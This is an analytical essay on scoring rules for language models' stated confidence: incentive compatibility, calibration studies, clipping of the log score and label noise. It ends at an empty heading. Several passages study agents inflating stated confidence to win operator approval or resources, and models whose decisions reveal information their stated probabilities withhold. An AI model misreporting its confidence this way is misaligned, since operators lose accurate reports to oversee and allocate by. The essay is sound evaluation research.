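Under a proper scoring rule, an agent that has a belief, knows the rule and cares only about its expected score does best by reporting what it believes. Economists call such a rule incentive compatible. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example of a rule that lacks this property. It pays a forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happens, which rewards her for claiming certainty about the most likely outcome. Scoring by the unsquared gap |c − z| creates the same incentive.

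*Certainty robustness* (2026), a benchmark, scores confidence with a rule that has the same fault. The model states a number x from 1 to 100, gains x points if its answer is right and loses x points if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is x(2p − 1), so the best report is 100 whenever p is above 50%. At 60%, the honest report earns 12 points on average and a report of 100 earns 20. *Certainty robustness* interprets a positive total as a sign that confidence is generally higher on right answers than on wrong ones, but a model with 60% accuracy that always states 50 averages +10 points per question, even though its confidence is the same on both.

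The Brier and log scores don't have this fault, but the incentive claim still needs several assumptions about the agent:

- It has a belief that it could report or misreport. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, make this assumption explicit for AI models.
- It knows the rule, or acts as if it did.
- It wants nothing except the score, and values a point equally whether the answer turns out right or wrong. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) describes this second condition as perhaps the biggest pitfall in paying people for their beliefs.
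- It cares about the average score and not about risk. Suppose a person's pay is 1 minus the Brier loss, and she values money by its square root. If she believes 80%, her best report is about 74%.
- Its report does not affect the outcome.

The last assumption is safe for quiz questions, since stating 90% confidence in an answer doesn't change whether it is correct. It can fail for agents. Suppose an agent states a confidence c that its plan will succeed, and its operators put more resources behind plans with higher confidence, so that the true chance of success is 0.3 + 0.5c. The only accurate report is 60%, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.24. If the agent states 100%, the chance of success rises to 80% and the expected loss falls to 0.20. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every strictly proper rule.

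### The measurement claim and the user's claim

The true conditional probability p has the lowest expected loss, and stating any other number c adds (c − p)² to the expected Brier loss. The algebra given at the start proves this without assuming that the forecaster has beliefs or wishes, so the result holds equally for a person, a language model and a lookup table of last year's success rates.

This measurement claim rests on assumptions about the test. The grader has to judge answers correctly, p has to be the share of correct answers in some class the evaluator has in mind, and p must not depend on the confidence the model reports. Since the claim is about expected loss, the test also needs enough questions for the average loss to be close to the expected loss.

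The threshold argument for the Brier score implies that a lower score means a lower average loss for people who act on the model's stated confidence. This holds if users take the number at face value, their thresholds and stakes are distributed the way the rule weights them, and their questions resemble those in the test. The model doesn't have to be optimizing the score, because users' losses depend only on the stated confidence and whether the answer is right.

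The guarantee is about an average over users, so a better score can leave a particular user worse off. Suppose a set of answers has a 70% chance of being right, and one model states 50% confidence in them while another states 81%. The second model has the smaller excess Brier loss (0.012 against 0.04). But a user who accepts only answers with at least an 80% chance of being right should reject these, and only the first model's stated confidence leads to that decision.

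An evaluator therefore doesn't need the incentive claim to compare models. The claim matters when someone wants to treat a good score as a sign of honesty or a bad one as a sign of dishonesty.

### Misreporting and misjudgement

A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 95% confidence has an expected Brier loss of 0.3625, of which 0.1225 is the penalty for the gap between 60% and 95%. Its expected log loss is 1.23, compared with 0.67 if it always stated 60%.

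This could happen in at least three ways. The model might overestimate its own accuracy. It might write 95% because that number usually follows this kind of answer in its training text. Or it might contain a good estimate of its accuracy but output a higher number. The confidences and outcomes are the same in all three cases, so the Brier score, the log score, ECE and any other formula that takes only c and z as inputs cannot distinguish between them.

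*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) favors the explanation from habit, arguing that a language model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. This plausibly explains where the numbers come from, but the evidence it cites, mainly that stated confidence tends to be too high, fits equally well with a model that misjudges itself.

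Evidence from outside the score can help. Xi and colleagues, for example, used a probe to find information in Qwen3-14B's activations that its stated confidence left out. But the probe's output may not be the model's real belief. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that fitting a probe requires labels for what is true, which brings in outside information.

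Yamin and colleagues use a model's decisions to test whether its stated probability sums up all the relevant information it uses. If the probability does, the decision should tell you nothing more about the outcome once you know the probability. They gave descriptions of patients from four diagnostic tasks to GPT-5 (at minimal and high reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked for a probability in one context and, in a separate context, for a decision to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

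In all sixteen combinations of model and task, the decisions carried information that the stated probabilities did not. Using the decision along with the stated probability to predict the outcome cut the squared error by 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other models. For two of the others, the interval included zero.

Some of this may be noise rather than withheld belief. A model that reasons afresh in each context gives a slightly different judgement each time, and two noisy judgements are usually more informative than one, even if both are sincere. Passing the test would not prove honesty either, since Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated enough agent could deliberately misreport and still pass.

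Token probabilities are a poor standard for checking what the model believes. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question sets and kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed. They varied only the text before the answer when they read its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

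That change moved the difference in ECE between token scores and stated confidence by 0.287 on average, compared with an average difference of 0.304 after the bare question. It also changed which measure was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. So a gap between a model's stated confidence and its token probability may reflect the prompt more than the model's candor.

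Kim and Kang also supplied answers themselves and asked the models only for their confidence in them. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, the stated confidence depended on which correct form they supplied. It barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it tended to be higher for wrong answers that the model itself had given.

If a model's stated confidence reflected its belief about a fact, the confidence should stay the same when a person is called by a different name. The result fits the explanation from habit fairly well, but a small model might also fail to recognize the less common name, which would be a misjudgement. The main tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

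### Telling the model about the score

The incentive claim would be more relevant to evaluation if models acted on scores described in their prompts, but the evidence that they do is weak.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points and abstaining earned 0. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100 and asked the models to state their confidence with each answer. The questions came from *Humanity's Last Exam*, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

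Stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty for wrong answers. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, each model's average confidence at penalties of 10 or more was within 0.02 of its average over all penalties. The paper's appendix rightly calls this "a desirable property", although its abstract presents it as a failure to take the penalties into account. The rule rewards only the choice between answering and abstaining, not the stated confidence. A penalty for wrong answers doesn't make an answer any less likely to be right, so an honest agent's confidence should stay the same. However, confidence would also stay the same if a model were stating a number out of habit.

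The abstentions are more revealing, because the points do depend on whether the model answers. An agent that wanted points would answer only when its confidence was above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% at a penalty of λ = 1, 91% at 10 and 99% at 100. The models answered almost every question at every penalty. At the high penalties, GPT-5-mini's confidence on *Humanity's Last Exam* averaged 67%, but only 26% of its decisions to answer or abstain matched what its confidence implied. Telling the models to base the decision on their confidence changed very little.

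This is good evidence that these models were not maximizing the stated score. It doesn't show that they are insensitive to instructions in general, because the wording of the prompt can matter more than the stakes. That prompt asked for a "best answer" and a confidence, which does little to encourage abstention.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* separates the effect of the stated threshold from the effect of restricting the reply format in twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, though a higher threshold should increase abstention.

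In one test in that paper, the prompt contained a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the scoring rule, and the models had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), they averaged 0.037. Because the prompt supplied the probability, the lack of a usable belief cannot explain why the models made almost no use of the threshold.

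Larger models do somewhat better. According to the same paper, the four frontier models in an earlier case study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than a model that always abstained.

None of these experiments scored the confidence number itself, but Yamin and colleagues tested the effect of telling a model that it would be scored. They compared their ordinary prompt with one in which they told the model that its reported probability would be evaluated by mean squared error, which is the Brier rule. For GPT-5 at both levels of effort and for DeepSeek-R1, the reported probabilities changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the ordinary prompt. Llama 4 Scout's probabilities changed considerably more.

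It is hard to conclude much from this. A model's numbers could have stayed stable because it was already reporting its belief or because it ignored the announcement. The measure of change does not show direction, so Llama's numbers may have moved toward the truth or away from it. The probabilities were also about patients, not the model's own answers, and the experiment did not include a log rule.

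Some evaluators tell the model the scoring rule anyway. The prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) includes a formula, a worked example and an instruction in capital letters to maximize the score. For a stated confidence c, the score is −(1 − c)² if the answer is right and −1 − c² if it is wrong. This is the negative Brier loss with an extra point subtracted for a wrong answer, so for a fixed answer the best report is still the true probability that it is right. To show that announcing the rule helps, evaluators would also have to ask the same questions without announcing it.

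*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) suggests one reason why stating a scoring formula in the prompt might have little effect. Models chose among reports about the factors behind an answer, and an auditing policy determined each report's payoff. When the prompt listed the expected payoffs, the models nearly always chose the report with the highest one, whether or not it was truthful. When the prompt only described the policy, they chose the truthful report much less often. A model needs to make the same kind of inference from a rule to its payoffs to work out that honest reporting minimizes expected squared error, and current models seem not to do much of this unprompted.

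People do not always report their true beliefs under a proper scoring rule either. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the binarized scoring rule, which rewards a better report with a higher chance of winning a fixed prize instead of a larger payment. In theory, the rule should work regardless of people's attitudes to risk, because anyone who wants the prize should want the best chance of winning it. But participants who were told about the incentives reported less truthfully than those who were not, and their reports were biased toward the middle of the scale.

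This result comes from people, so we can't infer from it how a language model would respond. But it suggests that explaining a proper rule can do harm, because the participants had beliefs and wanted the prize, and the explanation still made their reports less accurate.

### Evidence that there is something to report

Calling a model's stated confidence honest or dishonest only makes sense if the model has some internal estimate of whether its answer is right. There is fairly good evidence that many models do.

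In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran a four-part experiment on SimpleQA questions, which they converted to four-option multiple choice. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model.

First, each model had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option's token, calibrated on separate questions, and had the model rate its confidence in a separate pass. They then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. Low confidence in the first part predicted abstention in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as those of the alternatives they considered, such as the question's topic or how easily a search could find relevant text. The models' stated confidence also predicted abstention after accounting for token probability, even though it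 was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

In the third part, the researchers changed Gemma's activations directly. They averaged the activations separately over 25 questions where the model was confident and 25 where it was not, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the activations on other questions made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

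I would put less weight on this part than the paper's title suggests. The researchers chose the 50 questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining. The difference may therefore partly encode a tendency to choose the fifth option, which would make it less surprising that using it changes the abstention rate. The researchers attribute most of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, but that shift is very close to the behavior it is supposed to explain.

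In the last part, the prompt told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold. They abstained more as the threshold rose but did not follow it closely. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. The most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25%, so a model that applied the threshold to coherent probabilities would have answered every question.

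Another test is whether a model's decisions at several thresholds fit a single probability. If they do, the model should act at every threshold below that probability and at none above it, so its decisions should switch only once. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) checked this on problems with up to five features to consider. GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort passed every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash passed at least 95% of the time. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning passed on 71% of the simplest problems and 45% of the hardest. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found that, on up to 40% of questions, the small open models it tested made decisions that no fixed probability could explain.

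So it seems reasonable to say that the strongest reasoning models have beliefs about the chance of an event, and much less reasonable to say this of small ones. Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma's token probabilities and its stated confidence each leave out information that can be decoded from its activations. A stated number can therefore be related to an internal estimate and still report it unreliably, without any intent to mislead.

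### When the rule is the training loss

Training can make a proper rule affect a model's behavior without the model knowing about the rule. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, give a clear example. Their method has the model answer a question and then begin to state a confidence. At that point the model has a probability for each of the numbers from 0 to 100 that it could write next. Let q_i be the probability of writing the number i, rescaled so that these 101 probabilities sum to 1. The loss is

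Σ q_i (z − i/100)².

This is the average Brier loss over the numbers the model could write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one. Li and colleagues call it the tokenized Brier score. Training needs a right/wrong grade for each answer but no target value for the confidence. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected loss is p(1 − p) plus the average squared distance between the stated number and p. The same formula holds for any model whose stated confidence varies. The expected loss is smallest when the model puts all the weight on the number nearest to p.

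Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, and tested them on that dataset and four others. The table shows ECE before and after training.

| | HotpotQA | GSM8K | TriviaQA | StrategyQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 0.480 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.147 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 0.041 | 0.128 | 0.039 | 0.139 | 0.196 |
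| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 0.631 | 0.131 | 0.430 | 0.220 | 0.479 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 0.421 | 0.130 | 0.355 | 0.182 | 0.348 |
| Ministral-8B, before | 0.677 | 0.293 | 0.372 | 0.281 | 0.575 |
| Ministral-8B, after | 0.103 | 0.213 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.272 |

ECE fell in every case, and on average the method beat the three alternatives that Li and colleagues tried. Their claim that it is consistently better is slightly overstated, since other methods had lower ECE for Qwen on GSM8K and StrategyQA.

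The theorem establishes which confidence has the lowest loss, but not that training will find it. After training with this loss on HotpotQA, Qwen still had an ECE of 0.421 on that dataset, which is far from the minimum. The theorem also doesn't cover questions from other datasets. Llama's ECE fell by 92% on HotpotQA but by only 45% on average on the four new datasets, and Ministral's fell by 85% and 45%, respectively. Many ways of assigning confidence would give the same low loss on HotpotQA, so that loss can't determine which of them the model will apply to a mathematics problem. Rewarding Doubt had the same problem on CommonsenseQA.

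There is some evidence that these models learn more than which digits to write. Li and colleagues trained models to state confidence as percentages and then asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. The models still separated right answers from wrong ones better than the alternatives did, which suggests that training either created some estimate of correctness or improved access to one. This doesn't show that the models are now trying to score well. Training adjusts a model's parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, which can produce a model that states 60% when 60% is appropriate without representing the Brier score.

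The choice of scoring rule affects the results of training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of a model to forecast events, using a different proper rule as the reward for each. On 965 new questions, every version had a lower Brier score and lower ECE than the original model. The versions trained on the Brier and log scores each did best on the score they were trained on. You would expect this if the rule shapes what training selects for, and this explanation requires no assumption about the models' goals.

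Pretraining also uses a proper rule. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the loss for predicting the next token is the log score. This doesn't guarantee honest confidence, even in a well-trained language model, because the loss scores the probability of the next token in a document rather than the probability that the model's own answer is right.

Suppose writers in the training text follow a certain kind of answer with "95%" seven times out of ten, and only 60% of these answers are right. A model minimizes its log loss by giving the token "95" a probability of 70%. It would then be perfectly calibrated about what writers put next, but it would usually state 95% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time.

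### A second reward for sounding confident

Developers rarely train models on a scoring rule alone. If another part of the reward favors high confidence, the report that maximizes expected reward is no longer the true probability.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyze an agent that states a confidence before it acts and needs approval to go ahead. It receives a Brier reward with weight w_C, and a reward with weight w_A that it collects only if it gets approval. In the simplest version, the chance of approval equals the stated confidence and the task is worth 1, so the agent's expected reward, leaving out terms that do not depend on c, is

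−w_C (c − p)² + w_A c.

Setting the derivative to zero gives c = p + w_A/(2w_C), where c is the best confidence to state, p is the probability the agent believes, w_A is the weight on approval, and w_C is the weight on the Brier score. If w_A is a fifth of w_C, the best report is 10 percentage points too high, up to the limit of 100%, so an agent that believes 60% does best by stating 70%.

The log score limits this better near the top of the scale, because it penalizes small errors more heavily there. With the same weights, the best report for a belief of 50% is 60% under the Brier score and about 55% under the log score. For a belief of 90%, it is 100% under the Brier score and about 91.5% under the log score.

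A constant shift is easy to undo, since a reader who knows about it can subtract 10 points. A fixed approval threshold does more damage. Suppose the agent gets approval only if it states at least 80%, and it would accept up to 0.04 of extra expected Brier loss to get that approval. Raising the report from p to 80% adds (0.8 − p)² to the expected loss, which is less than 0.04 whenever p is above 60%. The agent then reports 80% for every answer with a true probability between 60% and 80%, and no later correction can separate them.

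The result holds even if the agent isn't scheming to get approval. Lovén and colleagues show that for a broad class of smooth reporting policies, ordinary gradient training also moves away from the calibrated report. In an experiment with 540 configurations, they generated several responses, kept the one with the highest combined reward, and found the inflated confidence they predicted. A reward that favors high confidence was always likely to select confident responses, so the experiment tests the size of the effect more than its existence, but it does illustrate how selection alone can inflate confidence.

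Human feedback could be a reward of this kind if raters prefer answers that sound sure. OpenAI's finding that such training worsened GPT-4's calibration is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it. An evaluator can measure the damage without knowing the cause. If training has pushed a model's stated confidence from 60% to 70% on answers that are right 60% of the time, its expected loss on those answers in a separate test with a plain Brier score is 0.25, whereas stating 60% would give 0.24.

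## The log score when a model says 0% or 100%

If a model states 100% confidence in an answer that turns out to be wrong, or 0% in one that turns out to be right, its log loss is infinite. As stated confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%, each extra nine (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) adds about 2.3 to the log loss, while the Brier loss levels off.

| Stated confidence in a wrong answer | Log loss | Brier loss |
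|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.98 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.998 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 |

If a model gives 0% to a correct answer or 100% to a wrong one even once in 10,000 answers, that answer's log score is infinite, and so is the model's average. The model therefore gets the same log score as one that always states 100% and is wrong half the time. Evaluators usually avoid this by changing the extreme values before taking logarithms, and how they change them can affect which model scores better.

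### How often models say 100%

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for an answer and a whole-number confidence rating from 0 ("no confidence") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). The table gives averages over three question sets, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions.

| | Most common value | Share of answers with that value | Accuracy at that value | Multiples of five |
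|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 94.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 90.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 88.7% |

No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible confidence values. A model that usually gives 95% has a log loss of 3.0 on a typical wrong answer, while one that usually gives 100% has an infinite loss. The difference may be little more than which round number each model tends to give.

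Some of these figures are inconsistent with each other. Gemini's overall accuracy was 78%, almost the same as its accuracy at 100, so it must have given 100 to about the same share of its right answers as of its wrong ones. Its AUROC then could not be much above 0.6, however well it ranked the remaining answers, but the paper reports 0.79. The figures for Qwen3-30B have the same problem. The accuracies at 100 are therefore uncertain.

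The preference for a few round numbers is better established. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B used only eight values when it classified the sentiment of film reviews in the SST-2 dataset, and stated exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Across four classification datasets, its five most common values covered 92% of answers on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly. The problem at 100% depends on the model and the task, however. Qwen3-32B never stated more than 98% on SST-2, so its log score there is finite.

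### Rounding up from 98%

A stated "100%" need not be a claim of certainty. Someone who thinks in multiples of five and is 98% sure of an answer will say 100%, because it is closer than 95%. Suppose a model does the same, and its answers really are right 98% of the time. The expected losses are:

| | States 95% | States 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0205 | 0.0200 |
| Log, without clipping | 0.110 | infinite |

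Suppose a model's answers are right 98% of the time and it can state either 95% or 100% confidence. Its expected Brier score is better if it says 100%, because that is closer to 98%. The unclipped log score favors 95%, and would even if the answers were right 99.99% of the time, because one wrong answer at 100% makes the score infinite. A model that rounds 98% up to 100% on 100 questions has an 87% chance of an infinite log score, although its stated confidence is off by only two points.

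Some answer formats force a model to round its confidence. Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20 because the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on it. The top two steps of that scale are 95% and 100%, while those of the 0 to 10 scale in Rewarding Doubt are 90% and 100%.

Still, most of the errors at 100% must come from ordinary overconfidence rather than rounding. If a model rounds well-calibrated estimates to the nearest multiple of five, its answers at 100% should be right at least 97.5% of the time. Gemini's were right about 79% of the time, if that figure is correct.

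A supporter of the log score can reply that an infinite loss is the right penalty for claiming certainty. A model that states 100% rules out being wrong, so a single wrong answer means it gave zero probability to its actual record of right and wrong answers. A model that was 98% confident could have stated 98%. Users who took the 100% literally would have had no reason to protect themselves against a mistake, just as the bettor with 100% confidence held no money back and lost everything.

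This reply is strong when the scale includes 99, the grading is certainly correct and users take 100% literally. It is much weaker on a scale with steps of five or ten points. Even when the infinite loss is justified, it makes the average useless for comparing models, because a model with one such mistake gets the same score as a model with 500.

### Clipping

The usual remedy for an infinite loss is clipping. The evaluator chooses a small number ε, raises any stated confidence below ε to ε, and lowers any above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. A wrong answer at 100% then has a loss of −ln ε, which is finite but depends entirely on the evaluator's choice of ε.

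The choice of clipping value ε can change which model ranks higher. Suppose models X and Y each answer 100 questions. X states 100% confidence on every question and gets 98 right, while Y states 90% and gets 90 right. Clipping leaves Y's confidence unchanged, so its log score is always 0.325. X's log score depends on ε and equals −0.98 ln(1 − ε) − 0.02 ln ε.

| ε | X's log score | Y's log score | Better score |
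|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.325 | X |
| 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.325 | X |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 | 0.325 | X |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.69 | 0.325 | Y |

Each time ε shrinks by a factor of ten, X's score rises by about 0.046, and the models' order changes when ε is near 9 × 10⁻⁸. The models and their answers are the same in every row. If X had stated 98% every time, its score would have been 0.098, so overclaiming adds almost nothing to its score at ε = 0.01 but adds six times 0.098 at ε = 10⁻¹⁵.

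The effect is larger for a model that is often wrong when it states 100%. By Dai and Wang's figures, about 14% of Gemini's answers were wrong but stated with 100% confidence. Those answers alone would contribute 0.66 to its log score at ε = 0.01, 0.99 at ε = 0.001 and 1.98 at ε = 10⁻⁶. Stating 50% on every question would give a total log score of 0.69.

Clipping can also change which stated confidence scores better in the rounding example. With ε = 0.001, stating 100% when the true probability is 98% has an expected log loss of 0.139, so stating 95% is still better, with a loss of 0.110. With ε = 0.01, the loss for stating 100% falls to 0.102, which makes 100% the better choice.

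### Why clipping keeps the rule proper but not strictly proper

Let p be the probability that the answer is right and c′ the confidence after clipping. The expected loss is

−p ln c′ − (1 − p) ln(1 − c′),

and its derivative with respect to c′ is

(c′ − p) / (c′(1 − c′)).

This is negative when c′ is below p and positive when c′ is above p, so the loss falls as c′ moves toward p from either side.

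If p is strictly between ε and 1 − ε, the loss is lowest at c′ = p, and only a stated confidence of p gives that value. If p is 1 − ε or more, the loss is lowest at c′ = 1 − ε, the highest value that clipping allows. Clipping changes every stated confidence above 1 − ε to that value, so any report from 1 − ε to 1, including p, gives the lowest loss. Likewise, if p is ε or less, any report from 0 to ε gives the lowest loss. The rule is therefore proper, because stating the true probability always gives the lowest loss, but it is not strictly proper, because other reports do equally well when p is within ε of 0 or 1.

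*Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves this result for language models that grade other models' work. The paper describes the best report as unique, which is true of the number after clipping but not of the number the model writes. In its training scheme, an output without a readable number gets a loss of −ln ε, the same as stating 0% or 100% and being wrong. Stating the true probability always has a lower expected loss, so the best policy is to always write a readable number.

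In terms of the threshold argument, clipping keeps the log score's weights on users' thresholds between ε and 1 − ε and sets the rest to zero. It also adds the same small constant, −ln(1 − ε), to the loss on every answer. With ε = 0.01, the score gives no weight to the threshold of a company that acts only above 99.9% confidence. A large ε therefore removes much of the log score's sensitivity near certainty.

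### The values of ε in use

Papers use very different values of ε. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) and *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni and colleagues) keep probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, while Raghu and colleagues use ε = 10⁻⁶. A wrong answer stated with 100% confidence therefore has a loss of 6.9 in the first two papers and 13.8 in the third.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues acknowledge that clipping rewards all reports within ε of either end equally, and argue that this can be disregarded when ε is small. They are right about the lost distinctions, because their scale has no step between 90% and 100%. But ε also determines when a model should state the top value. The threshold of 97.8% for stating 10 instead of 9 would be 96.0% with ε = 0.01 and 99.1% with ε = 10⁻⁶. (The clipped formula printed in the paper still gives the logarithm of zero for a wrong answer at full confidence.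 This is probably a misprint, since the text says that they clip both ends.)

The choice of ε also affects the log score of 6.351 that Raghu and colleagues found for the agent's stated confidence on Tau2-Bench. With ε = 0.001, no failed run could have had a loss above 6.9. Since 55.7% of the runs failed, the score would have been below about 4. That is still far worse than the 0.687 of a constant forecast, so the choice of ε changes the size of the improvement from recalibration but not the conclusion that the agent was badly overconfident.

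Li's results show that ε can matter even when scores are very low. Li combines the verdicts of many models on which of two responses is better and turns them into a probability. On the RewardBench 2 dataset, a panel of all 174 judges had a log score of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate judges. Each test used about 930 pairs of responses, so one wrong verdict at the clipping limit would add 0.007, as much as the whole difference between the panels. Li averaged over 100 random splits of the data, so a lucky split is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the splits all reuse the same 1,865 pairs, and a few confident errors could account for much of it.

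### Wrong answer keys

Clipping has a better justification than numerical convenience, which is that answer keys contain mistakes. Suppose the grader gives the wrong verdict on a share η of answers, whether or not the model was right. An answer with probability p of being right then has probability

(1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p

of being marked right. This is the confidence with the lowest expected loss under any strictly proper rule. If 2% of grades are wrong, a model that is certain and correct does best by stating 98%, and one with a true probability of 90% does best by stating 88.4%.

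Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) say in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this makes scoring rules no longer strictly proper. More exactly, the rules are still strictly proper, but for the probability that the grader marks the answer right. Both the Brier and log scores have this problem, but stating 100% raises the log loss far more. If 2% of grades are wrong, a model that is always right and always states 100% has an expected Brier loss of 0.0200, compared with 0.0196 for stating 98%. Its expected log loss is infinite, compared with 0.098 for stating 98%.

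Wrongly recorded outcomes can matter even on tests with few near-certain answers, as Paleka and colleagues show with a toy model. In the model, the true probabilities of yes/no questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so very few are close to either end. A forecaster knows each true probability and states it, but a share η of the outcomes is recorded wrongly. The expected log loss is then ½ + η.

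A second forecaster also knows the true probabilities but never goes below t or above 1 − t. The expected log loss becomes

½ + η − t(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − t).

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives

t = 2η/(1 + 2η).

When 2% of outcomes are wrong, this forecaster does best by keeping its stated probabilities between 3.8% and 96.2%.

At η = 0.02, limiting the forecasts reduces the expected loss only slightly, from 0.5200 to 0.5192. Stating η + (1 − 2η)p on every question would reduce it to 0.5186. The toy model is good evidence that honest forecasts are not optimal under label noise, but it doesn't show that the effect is large on a test with evenly spread probabilities. The effect would be much greater for a language model that states 99% or 100% most of the time.

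Paleka and colleagues cite earlier work that measured error rates of 1% to 5% when a search-based system determined the outcomes of forecasting questions. In the toy model, the best limits for those rates are 2.0% and 9.1%.

The assumption that errors are equally likely in both directions fits yes/no questions better than open ones. If the key to an open question is wrong, the grader will reject a right answer but will accept a wrong one only if it happens to match the key. The best confidence to report is then close to (1 − η)p. This makes little difference near 100%, because a model that is certain and correct should still state about 1 − η.

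Evaluators can therefore choose ε by checking a sample of grades by hand, estimating the error rate and setting ε no lower than that rate. This limits how much a model that correctly states 100% can lose when the answer key is wrong. The score no longer distinguishes between some probabilities near 0% or 100%, but the answer key isn't accurate enough to support those distinctions.

### Bounded rules

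An evaluator can instead choose a strictly proper rule whose penalty has an upper limit. The Brier score is the simplest, and Raghu and colleagues use a wider group called the beta family. It has two positive parameters, α and β, and these losses:

right answer: ∫ from c to 1 of t^(α−1) (1 − t)^β dt

wrong answer: ∫ from 0 to c of t^α (1 − t)^(β−1) dt

With α = β = 1, the loss is half the Brier loss. As both parameters approach zero, the rule approaches the log score. For any positive α and β, the rule is strictly proper and the loss on a wrong answer given with 100% confidence is finite.

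We can infer little from a limit on the penalty about how the rule behaves just below that limit. The table shows the loss on a wrong answer as a share of the loss at 100% confidence.

| Stated confidence | α = β = ½ | Brier | α = 2, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 87% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

Raghu and colleagues report the version with α = 2 and β = 4, and suggest that rules of this kind can emphasize overconfidence on failed tasks. That version emphasizes overconfidence at low thresholds, but it hardly distinguishes a wrong answer at 90% from one at 100%, so it is a poor substitute for the log score if the concern is false certainty.

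The version with α = β = ½ is a better compromise. In the rounding example, with a true probability of 98%, its expected loss is 0.0300 for stating 95% and 0.0314 for stating 100%. Like the log score, it gives 95% the better score, but its loss on a single answer never exceeds 1.57. However, few readers will have seen it before, and its values have no simple interpretation in bits or betting returns.

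Limiting the log loss directly is not a safe shortcut. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) scores the probability a model gives to each token of a passage, and caps the loss on any token at 2 so that a few very unlikely tokens don't dominate. It also tries a cap of 3, the square root of the loss, and the logarithm of one plus the loss. All four methods ranked the main models in the same order.

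That is reassuring for token scores, but these changes would make the log score improper for stated confidence. Suppose the loss is capped at 2 and a model is 80% likely to be right. Its expected loss is 0.50 if it states 80%, but 0.40 if it states 100%. Once the loss for a wrong answer reaches the cap, stating higher confidence doesn't increase it, but still lowers the loss for a right answer. Clipping the stated confidence avoids this because both losses stop changing at the same confidence level.

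### Changing what the model can say

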